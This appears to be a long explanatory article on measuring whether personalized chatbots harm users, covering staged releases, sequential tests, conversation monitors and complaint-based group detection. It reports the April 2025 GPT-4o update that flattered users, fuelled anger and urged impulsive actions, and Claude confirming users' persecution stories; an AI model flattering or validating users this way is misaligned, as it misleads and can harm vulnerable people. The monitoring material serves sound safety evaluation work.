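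Abeliuk and colleagues extended the method to social class, using Chilean first names and surnames. Most differences were small, but in employment advice, GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with users whose names suggested high status. Qwen-2.5 did the opposite, and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

### The same identity signalled in different ways

A model can learn about a user's race or gender from their name, dialect, past conversations or outright statements. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these signals lead to the same conclusions about personalization and bias. They gave three models 14.8 million prompts for medical, legal or salary advice, where the right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender.

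The signals often gave conflicting results. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model appeared to favour Black users according to at least one signal and white users according to another, and the difference was too large to be chance. The results for gender were similar. A tester who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a single signal is still a poor basis for declaring a model fair.

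Models detect some signals of a user's race much more often than others. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated it, about 10% from dialect, and less than 2% from past conversations. The signals also affect how complex the input is. Past conversations made it more complex and dialect made it simpler, and the text's reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations.

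Weeber and colleagues tested six kinds of signal on seven models and similarly found that explicit statements exaggerated the differences between groups compared with subtler signals. No single signal consistently gave the same results as real people's conversation histories. The one-sentence identities that Vijjini and colleagues used may therefore overstate how much refusals vary in a product that learns about its users mainly from their chats.

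Both studies measured advice and opinions rather than dangerous answers, but they suggest how to design a safety test. The tester should present information in the form the product stores, try more than one form, and report each result separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. An average over all signals could hide two real effects that cancel out.

### Testing more of the vulnerable users

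If 1% of users have a certain vulnerability, a random sample of 2,000 user states will include only about 20 of them. A team can deliberately include more vulnerable users and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose it tests 1,000 vulnerable users and 1,000 others, with one request each, and gets these invented results.

| | Harmful only with the history | Harmful only without it | Net increase |
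|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vulnerable users | 40 | 5 | 3.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 other users | 3 | 2 | 0.1 percentage points |

The raw average increase is 1.8 points, which is far too high for the whole population because half the sample is vulnerable. Weighting each group by its real share of users gives

0.01 × 3.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.13 percentage points.

The team now has a good estimate for vulnerable users, with a 95% interval from about 2.2 to 4.8 points. Its estimate for all users is poor, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.6 points, because a difference of one harmful answer receives 99% of the weight. Oversampling a group improves the estimate for that group but worsens the estimate for all users, which is usually worthwhile when the team is worried about that group.

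The correction requires knowing the group's true share of users. If the share is 2% instead of 1%, vulnerable users contribute twice as much harm to the total. The correction also assumes that the invented users resemble real ones with the same vulnerability.

To create more users with a given problem, a team can add conversations about it to existing histories, as Guo and colleagues did. They had each memory system generate memories from the expanded histories instead of editing the memories directly, which brings the results closer to what the product would store about a user with that problem.

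### Searching for bad user states

A team that doesn't know which users to worry about can search for them automatically. A program proposes changes to a user's memories, the model answers a set of requests with each version, and a judge scores the answers. The program keeps the versions that led to the most harmful answers, changes them again, and repeats the process. Pulipaka and colleagues built PersistBench with a similar search.

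Such a search can find combinations of memories that no tester would have thought of. But the failure rate on those combinations is almost no evidence of how often real users are harmed, because the search selected them for failing. For example, if a program tries a million combinations and finds 50 that cause failures, those 50 could match the memories of one user in ten or of nobody.

Tests built from known failures may not even show whether a new model is better or worse. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked whether results on these prompts predicted which types of forbidden content became more or less common in real use, counting only types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from these prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance, while predictions from replaying ordinary conversations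 were right 92% of the time. The comparison covers only a few types of content from one company.

A search will also flag some user states by chance. If 10,000 user states each have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, sampling one answer from each will produce about ten failures, even though no state is worse than the others. The team can filter out these failures by rerunning each one several times, since a chance failure will rarely recur.

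To get from a confirmed failure to a rate, the team has to work out what the bad states have in common and count how many real users fit that description. Suppose the failures all involve a memory of an overdose together with a job in a pharmacy, and 0.02% of users have both. The team then tests a fresh random sample of those users' states, not the ones that the search selected. If personalization adds harmful answers to 15% of their relevant requests, the increase across all users is

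0.0002 × 0.15 = 0.00003, or 3 per 100,000 such requests,

if everyone makes these requests equally often. Other bad combinations that the search missed could add to this figure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest a more direct route for replayed traffic, which is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the bias. That would make rare failures easier to find, but not those that depend on abilities the old conversations never called on.

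## Releasing in stages and monitoring live conversations

Tests before release use invented users or old conversations, so they can't show how memories build up under a new version or how people react to it. Developers can observe both by giving the new version to a small share of real users first and comparing them with the rest. The comparison reveals a safety regression only if it measures harm, which OpenAI's comparison in April 2025 did not do.

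### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by the next day it had reached all ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million users a week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

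OpenAI had checked the update in four ways, including an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered malicious users, with some questions on topics such as suicide |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model felt slightly off |
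| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The company launched because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on New York Times reporting, says that an internal team warned specifically about sycophancy and that managers overrode the warning because they prioritized how often users came back. But OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the warning came from a team other than the hands-on testers.

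The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

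OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. That lack of evidence does little to rule out a severe regression in a small group of users.

The timing makes the role of memory even harder to judge. On 10 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations. Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes two men who trace their wives' delusions to that upgrade. Their recollections aren't enough to separate the effect of the memory upgrade from the effects of the GPT-4o update or anything else in the women's lives. Withholding the memory upgrade from a random group of users would have helped OpenAI separate these effects.

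By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not said whether it checked the memories that ChatGPT saved during those days. Memories saved by a faulty version can keep affecting answers after the developer withdraws that version.

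OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an extra trial phase for volunteers.

A few months later, OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in live use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This is a much better measure than approval. But the card doesn't give absolute rates or separate results for users with and without the memory feature, so it can't show whether personalization made GPT-5 more sycophantic.

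### How to release in stages

Software companies already have a routine for cautious releases, called a canary test. Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes how a company first sends an update to a small random subset of devices, compares them in real time with devices on the old version, and aborts the release if performance gets worse. A chatbot developer can adapt this to users and harm rates:

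1. Randomly assign each user to the new version or to a holdout group, which stays on the previous or unpersonalized version.
2. Decide in advance which harms to measure and how large an increase would stop the release.
3. Run each stage long enough for memories to build up.
4. Compare harm rates as well as satisfaction, and extend the release only if both are acceptable.

The developer should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one version of the model because memories carry over between conversations. If one user's conversations alternated between versions, a bad memory written by the new version could cause a harmful answer from the old one, and the two would look equally unsafe.

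Users who have turned memory off can't serve as the holdout. They may care more about privacy, have fewer personal conversations, or have turned memory off because it had already caused trouble.

With four random groups, a developer can look for both kinds of safety regression at once. Two groups get the old version and two get the new one, and in each pair only one group has personalization. This design could have separated the effects of ChatGPT's memory upgrade and the GPT-4o update. However, people in a holdout may miss improvements for months, so the developer should keep the holdout no larger than necessary and give urgent safety fixes to everyone.

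The table shows what successive stages could detect in a product with 1.2 billion users, for a known group that makes up 1% of them and has a harm rate of 0.1%. It assumes a holdout of the same size, one conversation per user, a perfect judge and 80% power.

| Share of users with the new version | Users | Members of the group | Smallest detectable rise in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 1,200 | From 0.1% to 0.8% |
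| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 12,000 | From 0.1% to 0.23% |
| 1% | 12 million | 120,000 | From 0.1% to 0.135% |

Small stages therefore catch severe regressions, and larger stages catch milder ones. If the group's harm rate rose to 5%, the smallest stage would harm about 60 of its members and a full release would harm 600,000.

A stage that finds no significant increase in harmful conversations doesn't necessarily show that the release is safe. Suppose the developer will accept an increase of at most 0.05 percentage points in the share of users with a harmful conversation. In the first stage, 60 of 50,000 users on the new version have one, compared with 50 of 50,000 in the holdout. The increase is 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.06. It isn't significant, but the true increase could be above the limit, so the developer should collect more data before extending the release. With the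 same rates among 200,000 users on each side, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.04 points, and the release could go ahead.

The length of a stage should depend on how quickly risky memories form. If a new user has a 5% chance each week of mentioning something that later leads to harmful answers, 5% of new users will have done so after one week and 46% after twelve. The developer can release to more users before twelve weeks have passed, but should keep comparing the earliest users with the holdout, because harms that take months to develop will appear in the earliest users first.

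### What five days of personalization changed

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment that randomly split 992 people into three groups. Each person talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The first group's chatbot remembered nothing from earlier days, the second group's received summaries of the previous conversations, and the third group's received a profile that a model had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and hobbies.

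| Outcome | Memory group compared with control | Questionnaire group compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Willingness to take advice after the first day | Lower | Lower |
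| Personal details shared in conversation | Rose faster | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | No significant difference | Higher |

Over the days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to personalization.

The lower willingness to take advice is harder to explain. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But on the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no memories and differed from the control only in its instructions on how to personalize. The instructions alone may explain the effect, at least in that group.

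The results on personal details show why developers should examine conversations as well as survey users. The groups gave similar ratings of how intimate their conversations were, but the number of personal details people shared rose by about 0.25 a day with memory and 0.16 without it. Sharing more gives the system more information to use later, though it isn't harmful in itself. The researchers did not correct the result on sharing for the number of outcomes they tested, so it needs confirmation.

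This is fairly good evidence against a large average effect on closeness or overreliance within five days, but it provides little evidence about rare harms. A version that seriously harmed one user in 1,000 would have a 72% chance of seriously harming nobody in a group of about 330. The researchers also set the topics and told the chatbot to keep to them, so the conversations were probably tamer than many real ones.

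In an earlier two-day pilot with 119 people, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. The researchers fixed this by changing its instructions before the main study. A small first stage can catch a fault that is common enough.

### What can spoil the comparison

Of the 1,107 people who completed the first day of the DeepMind study, 9.75% dropped out before the end. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between groups, but different kinds of people may have left each group. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 of 10,000 users in the first week. Half of the harmed users quit, along with 950 others. A developer who counts only the remaining 9,000 users will find 50 who were harmed, or 0.56%, instead of 1%. The developer should count everyone from the day of assignment, including people who later leave.

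Harm can also keep people using a product. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot may talk to it for hours a day and account for a large share of its conversations. The developer should therefore report the share of assigned users who had a harmful conversation, as well as the rate per conversation.

Shared accounts mix the memories of different people. A teenager who uses a parent's account may get answers meant for an adult, and the developer's records will show only one user. One person may also have two accounts, one in the holdout and one in the group that gets the new version. If 10% of holdout users' conversations take place on the new version, the measured difference between the groups will be about 10% too small.

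Existing users in both groups start the test with memories that the old version wrote, so a short test mostly misses any fault in how the new version writes memories. A developer can test new accounts separately, since all their memories come from the version under test. Turning memory off for existing users doesn't give a clean baseline, since they may repeat wrong answers they already believe.

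Training can undermine the comparison even if the groups never share an account. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) analyzes recommendation systems that a company repeatedly updates with recent user data. If data from both groups goes into the same training set, the next model differs from the one that either group's data alone would have produced, which biases the comparison.

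A chatbot trained on ratings has the same problem. If personalization leads people to reward flattery, their ratings make the shared model more flattering, including for the holdout group. Both groups get worse, and the difference between them shrinks. A small test also understates what would happen after a full release, because a test group with 1% of users supplies only about 1% of the ratings.

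The 2023 paper proposes weighting the training data to reduce the bias. A developer could also stop training on feedback during the test, but that would hide any harm that comes from feedback. Training a separate model for each group would reveal that harm but leave the smaller group's model with very little data. With any of these options, the developer can check whether both groups are getting worse by comparing the holdout's current harm rate with its earlier one.

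### Why daily checks need a different test

A team that monitors a live release will want to check the results every day. But an ordinary significance test has a false alarm rate of 5% only if the team checks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. The difference between two equally safe groups varies by chance, so each extra check adds to the risk of a false alarm. If the team checks at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 14% with 5 checks, 25% with 20 and 32% with 50.

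Sequential tests solve this problem. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes the ones Netflix developed for canary tests. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* extends the approach to counts, such as the number of errors each software version produces.

A simple version for harmful conversations works like a bet. The team assigns equal numbers of users to the new and old versions and starts with a score of 1. Whenever a harmful conversation occurs on the new version, the team multiplies the score by 4/3. Whenever one occurs on the old version, it multiplies the score by 2/3. If the versions are equally safe, each case is equally likely to come from either side, and the average multiplier is

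½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1.

The score then has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks. The team can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%. For example, after 17 cases on the new version and 4 on the old, the score is

(4/3)¹⁷ × (2/3)⁴ ≈ 26,

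and the team stops the release.

The multipliers depend on the increase the team wants to detect. If the new version doubles the harm rate, two thirds of the cases will come from it instead of half, which gives a multiplier of (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3. The table shows roughly how many cases the team needs on average before the alarm.

| True increase in the harm rate | Harmful conversations before the alarm |
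|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 |
| 5 times | 18 |
| 10 times | 14 |

An ordinary test needs about 56 cases to detect a doubling of the harm rate. The sequential test needs about as many on average, and it can stop much sooner when the regression is severe. However, some sequential tests will need far more cases than the average, and with these multipliers an increase of less than about 40% may never raise an alarm. The team should count only each user's first harmful conversation, because one user whose stored memory repeatedly causes harmful responses could otherwise trigger the alarm alone.

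Some continuously updated results lack this protection. Spotify warns that stopping a test once it shows, for example, a 95% probability that one version is better doesn't control false alarms unless the designers chose the stopping rule carefully. A team can also use both kinds of test, monitoring harm sequentially and analyzing satisfaction once at the end.

Safety teams usually monitor many harms at once, and Lindon notes that a single canary test may track hundreds of measures. Each extra measure makes false alarms more likely unless the team corrects for the number of measures.

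### Monitoring individual conversations

A developer also needs a monitor that checks each reply as it appears, because a sequential test can stop a release but can't protect someone in the middle of a dangerous conversation.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied a simple monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. After every turn, a separate model estimates the probability that the conversation is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold, and the developer can then halt the reply or pass the conversation to a person.

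The threshold has to allow for repeated checks. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm on each turn, independently, it would wrongly flag 18% of safe conversations with 20 turns. Schirmer and colleagues therefore set the threshold using whole conversations that people or models have already labeled. With *n* safe conversations and a target false alarm rate of *ε*, they choose the highest threshold that wrongly flags *k* of them, where

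(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

With 999 safe conversations and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The false alarm rate on new conversations will then be at most 5% on average. A stricter version of the method keeps the rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence, but usually misses more harm.

This guarantee covers only false alarms. How much harm the monitor catches depends on the model that estimates safety. With a model trained for the specific task, the monitor caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset. With a general safety model, it caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks in a different dataset, which had longer conversations.

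The guarantee also requires the labeled conversations to resemble those in live use. Personalization makes this difficult because memories grow and users' conversations differ. Even if the false alarm rate stays at 5% on average, it could be 4% for most users and far higher for those who often discuss their illness. Most alarms may still be false, because most conversations are safe.

For harms that build up more slowly, a developer could use the detectors for eight risky behaviours that Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft published in November 2026. Checking every reply for every behaviour with a language model would be expensive, so a cheap classifier first picks out suspicious replies and a language model checks only those. On about 10,000 replies from WildChat, this cut the number of language model checks by 97.1%, from roughly 80,500 to 2,300.

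On human-labeled test replies, 86% of the two-step detector's flags were correct, and it found 76% of the risky behaviours, averaged over the eight types. On conversations from the companion app Replika, only an estimated 76% of its flags were correct. Many of those conversations included role-play, which the researchers had left out of the training data. A developer of a companion product would need to test the detector on role-play before relying on it.

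A detector like this can miss some cases and still be useful for comparing the personalized group with the holdout, as long as it misses a similar share in each. The developer could also track how many users see the same behaviour repeatedly.

### Rare, private and delayed harms

Monitoring covers only the conversations that a developer is allowed to examine. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, they used data only from users who let OpenAI use it to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy, but people may choose a temporary chat because the topic is sensitive. Monitoring could also miss a regression among users who refuse to share their data.

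Sampling can also miss harms concentrated in a small group of users. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A harm confined to a group that sends 1% of all messages would be at that limit if it occurred in 1 of every 2,000 of the group's messages. Sampling more of the group's messages would help, if the developer can identify its members.

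Identifying safety regressions in live conversations can conflict with privacy. Akpinar and colleagues recommend avoiding routine human review of these conversations, encrypting the monitoring results and deleting them once they are no longer needed. They also warn against using safety flags to judge individual users. These precautions are sensible but make it harder to find false alarms or harms that depend on the user's situation. A developer could ask a small group of users for permission to review their conversations and memories in full, though the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

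OpenAI notes that companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers, so the best evidence of how a model behaves in live use often stays with the company that built it.

Some harms take longer to appear than any stage of a release lasts. OpenAI noticed the April 2025 flattery within days of a release to all users, but the risks to a small number of vulnerable people took much longer to emerge. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, doctors had linked the model to delusions, and The Decoder reports that a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides and other serious harm involving ChatGPT users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cautions that such associations don't prove that a chatbot caused the harm.

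A long-running holdout could provide better evidence about causes. If the developer keeps a record of who was in each group, it can survey both groups months later about their health, relationships and dependence on the chatbot. The survey should include people who have stopped using the product, since they may have been harmed the most.

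## Finding which groups of users are harmed

A staged release can show that harm has increased without showing which users are affected. A developer who already suspects that certain groups are being harmed can compare them. Users' complaints are one easily collected source of evidence.

### Betting on who files the reports

Suppose a chatbot has a button for reporting harmful answers. Users whose memories mention an illness make up 5% of users but file 25% of the reports. This could be a sign of harm or a run of chance, and the developer wants to know which while reports are still arriving. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test for this situation:

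1. List the groups, which may overlap, and find each group's share of all users, *μ*₀.
2. Choose a factor *β*. A group counts as a problem if its share of reports exceeds *β* times its share of users.
3. Give each group a score of 1. After every report, multiply the score by 1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*₀), where *x* is 1 if the reporter belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The bet *λ* lies between 0 and 1.
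4. Flag a group when its score reaches the number of groups divided by the false alarm rate *α*.

The paper writes the same rule with logarithms. For *K* groups, the evidence after report *t* is

*ω*ₜ = *ω*ₜ₋₁ + ln(1 + *λ*ₜ(*x*ₜ − *βμ*₀)),

and the test flags the group at ln(*K*/*α*).

This is the same kind of bet as the sequential test for staged releases. With *μ*₀ at 5%, *β* at 2 and *λ* at 1, a report from the group multiplies its score by 1.9 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. As before, the score has no tendency to grow if nothing is wrong, which here means that the group files no more than the 10% of reports that *β* allows. If it files 25 of the first 100 reports, the score is

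1.9²⁵ × 0.9⁷⁵ ≈ 3,400.

In practice *λ* starts at zero, and a formula adjusts it after each report, using only the reports so far.

The last step is a Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold to account for testing many groups. With a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 20 for one group and 2,000 for 100 groups. At 2,000, each group has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false flag, so the chance of any false flag among the 100 groups is at most 1 in 20. Because the evidence from successive reports multiplies, the number of reports needed grows much more slowly than the threshold. A group that files 25% of reports needs about 37 reports in total to reach 20 and about 93 to reach 2,000, or 2.5 times as many.

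The size of the group matters more. A group with 0.1% of users that files 1% of reports, ten times its share, needs about 1,500 reports to reach 2,000. Part of the delay comes from capping *λ* at 1, which is needlessly cautious for small groups. Setting *λ* to 4 would be just as valid and would cut the number of reports needed to about 940.

### When some groups report more than others

Some people complain more readily than others. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users is the product of two ratios. One is its relative risk, meaning its rate of harm compared with the average for all users. The other is its number of reports per harmed user, again compared with the average. If the product is at least 1.75 and the group over-reports by at most 25%, its relative risk is at least

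1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

The group therefore suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average. But the reports alone are not enough to check the 25% limit on over-reporting. If the group over-reports by 75%, its risk could be average. A group that reports half as often as others would need 3.5 times the average risk to reach the same relative report rate of 1.75.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried this on US mortgage data from 2019, where they knew which applicants lenders had refused despite healthy finances. They simulated who would complain across 115 groups. In the least favourable version, applicants with poor finances complained the most. With *β* at 1.6, a quicker, less strict test raised its first alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The betting test took 1,688 reports and flagged groups with an average relative risk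 of 1.71.

### Young men and the COVID-19 vaccine

The paper's best evidence comes from real reports of possible vaccine side effects, which US health agencies collect from patients, doctors and manufacturers. Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports had arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, a false alarm rate of 10%, and a threshold of twice the expected share.

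The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising the threshold to three times the expected share delayed the first alarm only to the 80th report. The test was this fast partly because the reports happened to arrive in a favorable order. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

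The researchers also knew in advance to look at myocarditis. In 2021, that knowledge came from doctors who described individual cases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors at first discussed myocarditis as a problem for vaccinated people in general, and only later analysis of the reports showed that it was concentrated in younger men. The test is good at this later task of finding who is affected by a known harm.

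### From vaccines to chatbots

A chatbot company has some advantages over a health agency. It knows how many users belong to each group, whereas the vaccine researchers had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the shares for age and sex. It can also define groups by anything it has on record. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, and a developer could group users by the version of the program that wrote their profiles. Each group's share of conversations is usually a better baseline than its share of users, because a test based on share of users will flag heavy users just for seeing more answers.

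The test compares groups, so it can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally. The flattery of April 2025 might have left every group's share of reports unchanged, but it came to light because so many people posted about it. Dai, Raji and colleagues warn that failures that affect only a few users may never attract such attention, but a test by group could catch them.

An excess of reports from a group also doesn't show that personalization is to blame, since the group might fare just as badly without it. It helps to compare them with a holdout, a randomly chosen set of similar users who don't get personalization. Suppose users whose stored memories mention an illness file 40 reports with personalization, and an equally large holdout files 20. A general readiness to complain can't explain the difference, because both sides contain the same kind of people. Personalization could still change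 how willing they are to complain, for example by making them fonder of the chatbot.

Reports are least useful for harms that users don't notice. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution, and a user who believes such a story has no reason to report the answer. Some users in the same data did recognize a harm later, and came back to say they regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Dai, Raji and colleagues would also accept reports from people close to a user, such as the partner of someone who has come to believe they are a "chosen one".

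For harms that nobody reports, the developer can run the same test on a random sample of conversations and count those that a judge flags and a person confirms. These counts don't depend on how often each group reports harm, but they are still biased if the judge's error rate differs between groups.

### Repeat reporters and news stories

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the next report has at most a *βμ*₀ chance of coming from the group, regardless of what has happened so far. Real complaints can easily violate this condition.

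A single user can push a group's score past the threshold by filing repeated reports. In the example with 100 groups, a user with an illness who files 12 reports in a row multiplies the group's score by 1.9¹² ≈ 2,200, which passes the threshold of 2,000. As with harmful conversations in a staged release, the developer should count only each user's first report of a given harm. That won't stop an organized campaign by many accounts, so someone should also check that the reported conversations took place and contain the harm.

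News coverage is harder to deal with because the reports come from different people. Suppose a newspaper describes a man whose chatbot gave him dangerous advice about his diabetes, and readers with diabetes then check their old conversations and report similar answers. Their share of reports jumps even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

A burst of posts after a product launch can greatly change the mix of complaints. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia et al., 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, posts rose to about 700 a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. At least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional attachment or support, although OpenAI estimates that such topics make up less than 2% of ChatGPT messages. Many of these people had a real grievance, but a developer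 who took the 30% as a share of all affected users would be far off.

When a news article may have prompted a rise in reports, the developer can ask users when the harmful answer appeared and sort the reports by that date to separate old harms from new ones. The developer can also check complaints about problems the article didn't mention. If people with diabetes suddenly report more problems of every kind, they are probably just paying more attention. A randomized holdout is the best protection against mistaking this attention for new harm, because its members read the same news.

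### Groups nobody listed

Nobody can list every combination of memories in advance, so developers also need methods that search for harmed groups. Three kinds of methods are useful, but each can give misleading results.

A tree splits users into groups by how much personalization changes their rate of harm. Building one requires a randomized comparison, a record of who had a harmful conversation, and a table of facts about each user. A program tries every possible split, such as under or over 25, and keeps the one where the increase in harm differs most between the two groups. It then splits each group again. The result is a readable description, such as "users under 25 whose memories mention dieting". A tree would have found the young women in the earlier invented example, where personalization seemed to help every age group and both sexes when a tester checked age and sex separately. The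 method can fail if the effects cancel out exactly, because then no first split shows a difference.

Trees often produce false discoveries when harms are rare. If a final group has 1,000 users on each version and a harm rate of 0.1% on both, chance alone will produce at least three more harmed users on the new version about 4% of the time. A tree with 100 such groups would therefore contain about four false discoveries. Developers can reduce the problem by using half of the users to choose the splits and the other half to measure the effects. The splits may also fail to identify the cause of the harm. For example, a tree might pick out people who chat after midnight when the real cause is a memory about depression.

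Scan statistics, which epidemiologists use to look for disease outbreaks, need the same data but score whole combinations of facts directly. If the two versions have equal numbers of users and are equally safe, about half of the harmed users in any combination should be on the new version. For *a* harmed users on the new version and *b* on the old, with *n* = *a* + *b* and *a* larger than *b*, the score is

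*a* ln(2*a*/*n*) + *b* ln(2*b*/*n*).

A small combination with 14 harmed users against 2 scores 5.1, and a larger one with 65 against 35 scores 4.6, so the search can find both a severe problem that affects a few users and a milder one that affects many.

The highest of thousands of scores will be large even if nothing is wrong. To allow for this, the developer shuffles the labels that show which version each user had, repeats the whole search, and records the highest score. The developer does this many times, say 1,000. If the real highest score beats 95% of those from the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. Some group is then probably worse off, but the search may not have identified exactly who is in it. For example, if the update harms everyone whose memories mention dieting, the highest-scoring combination might be dieters in six particular countries, because the other countries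 happened to have few cases.

Clustering starts from the conversations themselves, whereas trees and scans can use only facts that someone has recorded. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic uses. One model summarizes each conversation without private details, a program groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title. Staff can then browse the groups without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

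Clustering can reveal a problem nobody thought of, but small groups tend to disappear from the results. To protect privacy, the system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.5% of conversations for a group that produces 1% of all conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations would include only five harmful ones from that group. The developer would need a million conversations to reach 50, and even then those 50 might not end up in the same cluster. Anthropic drops the minimum sizes when it uses the system for safety investigations, and restricts the results to a few authorized staff. Tamkin and colleagues still say the system isn't useful for rare behaviours, and treat its results as leads for further investigation.

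The system also groups conversations by topic, so a woman with a history of anorexia who asks for a meal plan will be in the same cluster as everyone else who asks for one. To find her, the developer would have to cluster users' memories or include in each summary what the chatbot knew about the user.

Clustering only the conversations that a judge has flagged may be more practical. When Anthropic did this, some clusters were false alarms about job applications and Dungeons & Dragons. Since most flags are wrong when a harm is rare, removing whole clusters of false alarms could save reviewers a lot of work.

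Outsiders can't see private conversations, but they can search public posts. Dai, Garcia and colleagues used a program to find recurring themes in Reddit posts, then tested whether a theme was becoming more common, using a sequential test that allows daily checks. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy would have raised an alarm on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the GPT-4o update. But the researchers chose that theme in hindsight. Their method would also have raised an alarm at about the same time for posts thanking ChatGPT, and people might not have recognized those as a warning. When the researchers used the themes the program had found in early 2023, the test for therapy posts never raised an alarm. An increase in posts about therapy also doesn't show that anyone has been harmed.

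### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Whichever method a developer uses, the group with the highest measured harm rate will probably look worse than it is. Suppose 100 separate groups of 10,000 users all have a true harm rate of 0.1%. Each should have about 10 harmed users, but at least one group will more likely than not have 19 or more. That group appears to have almost twice the normal rate, but in a new sample it would probably have about 10.

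Correcting for the number of groups prevents most false alarms, but flagged groups still tend to look worse than they are. To keep the overall false alarm rate below 5%, the developer would flag a group only if it had at least 23 harmed users. A group whose rate really has doubled, to 0.2%, reaches 23 only when chance pushes its count above the expected number, which happens about 28% of the time. When it does, it has 25.5 harmed users on average, so its rate appears to have risen to more than two and a half times its original level.

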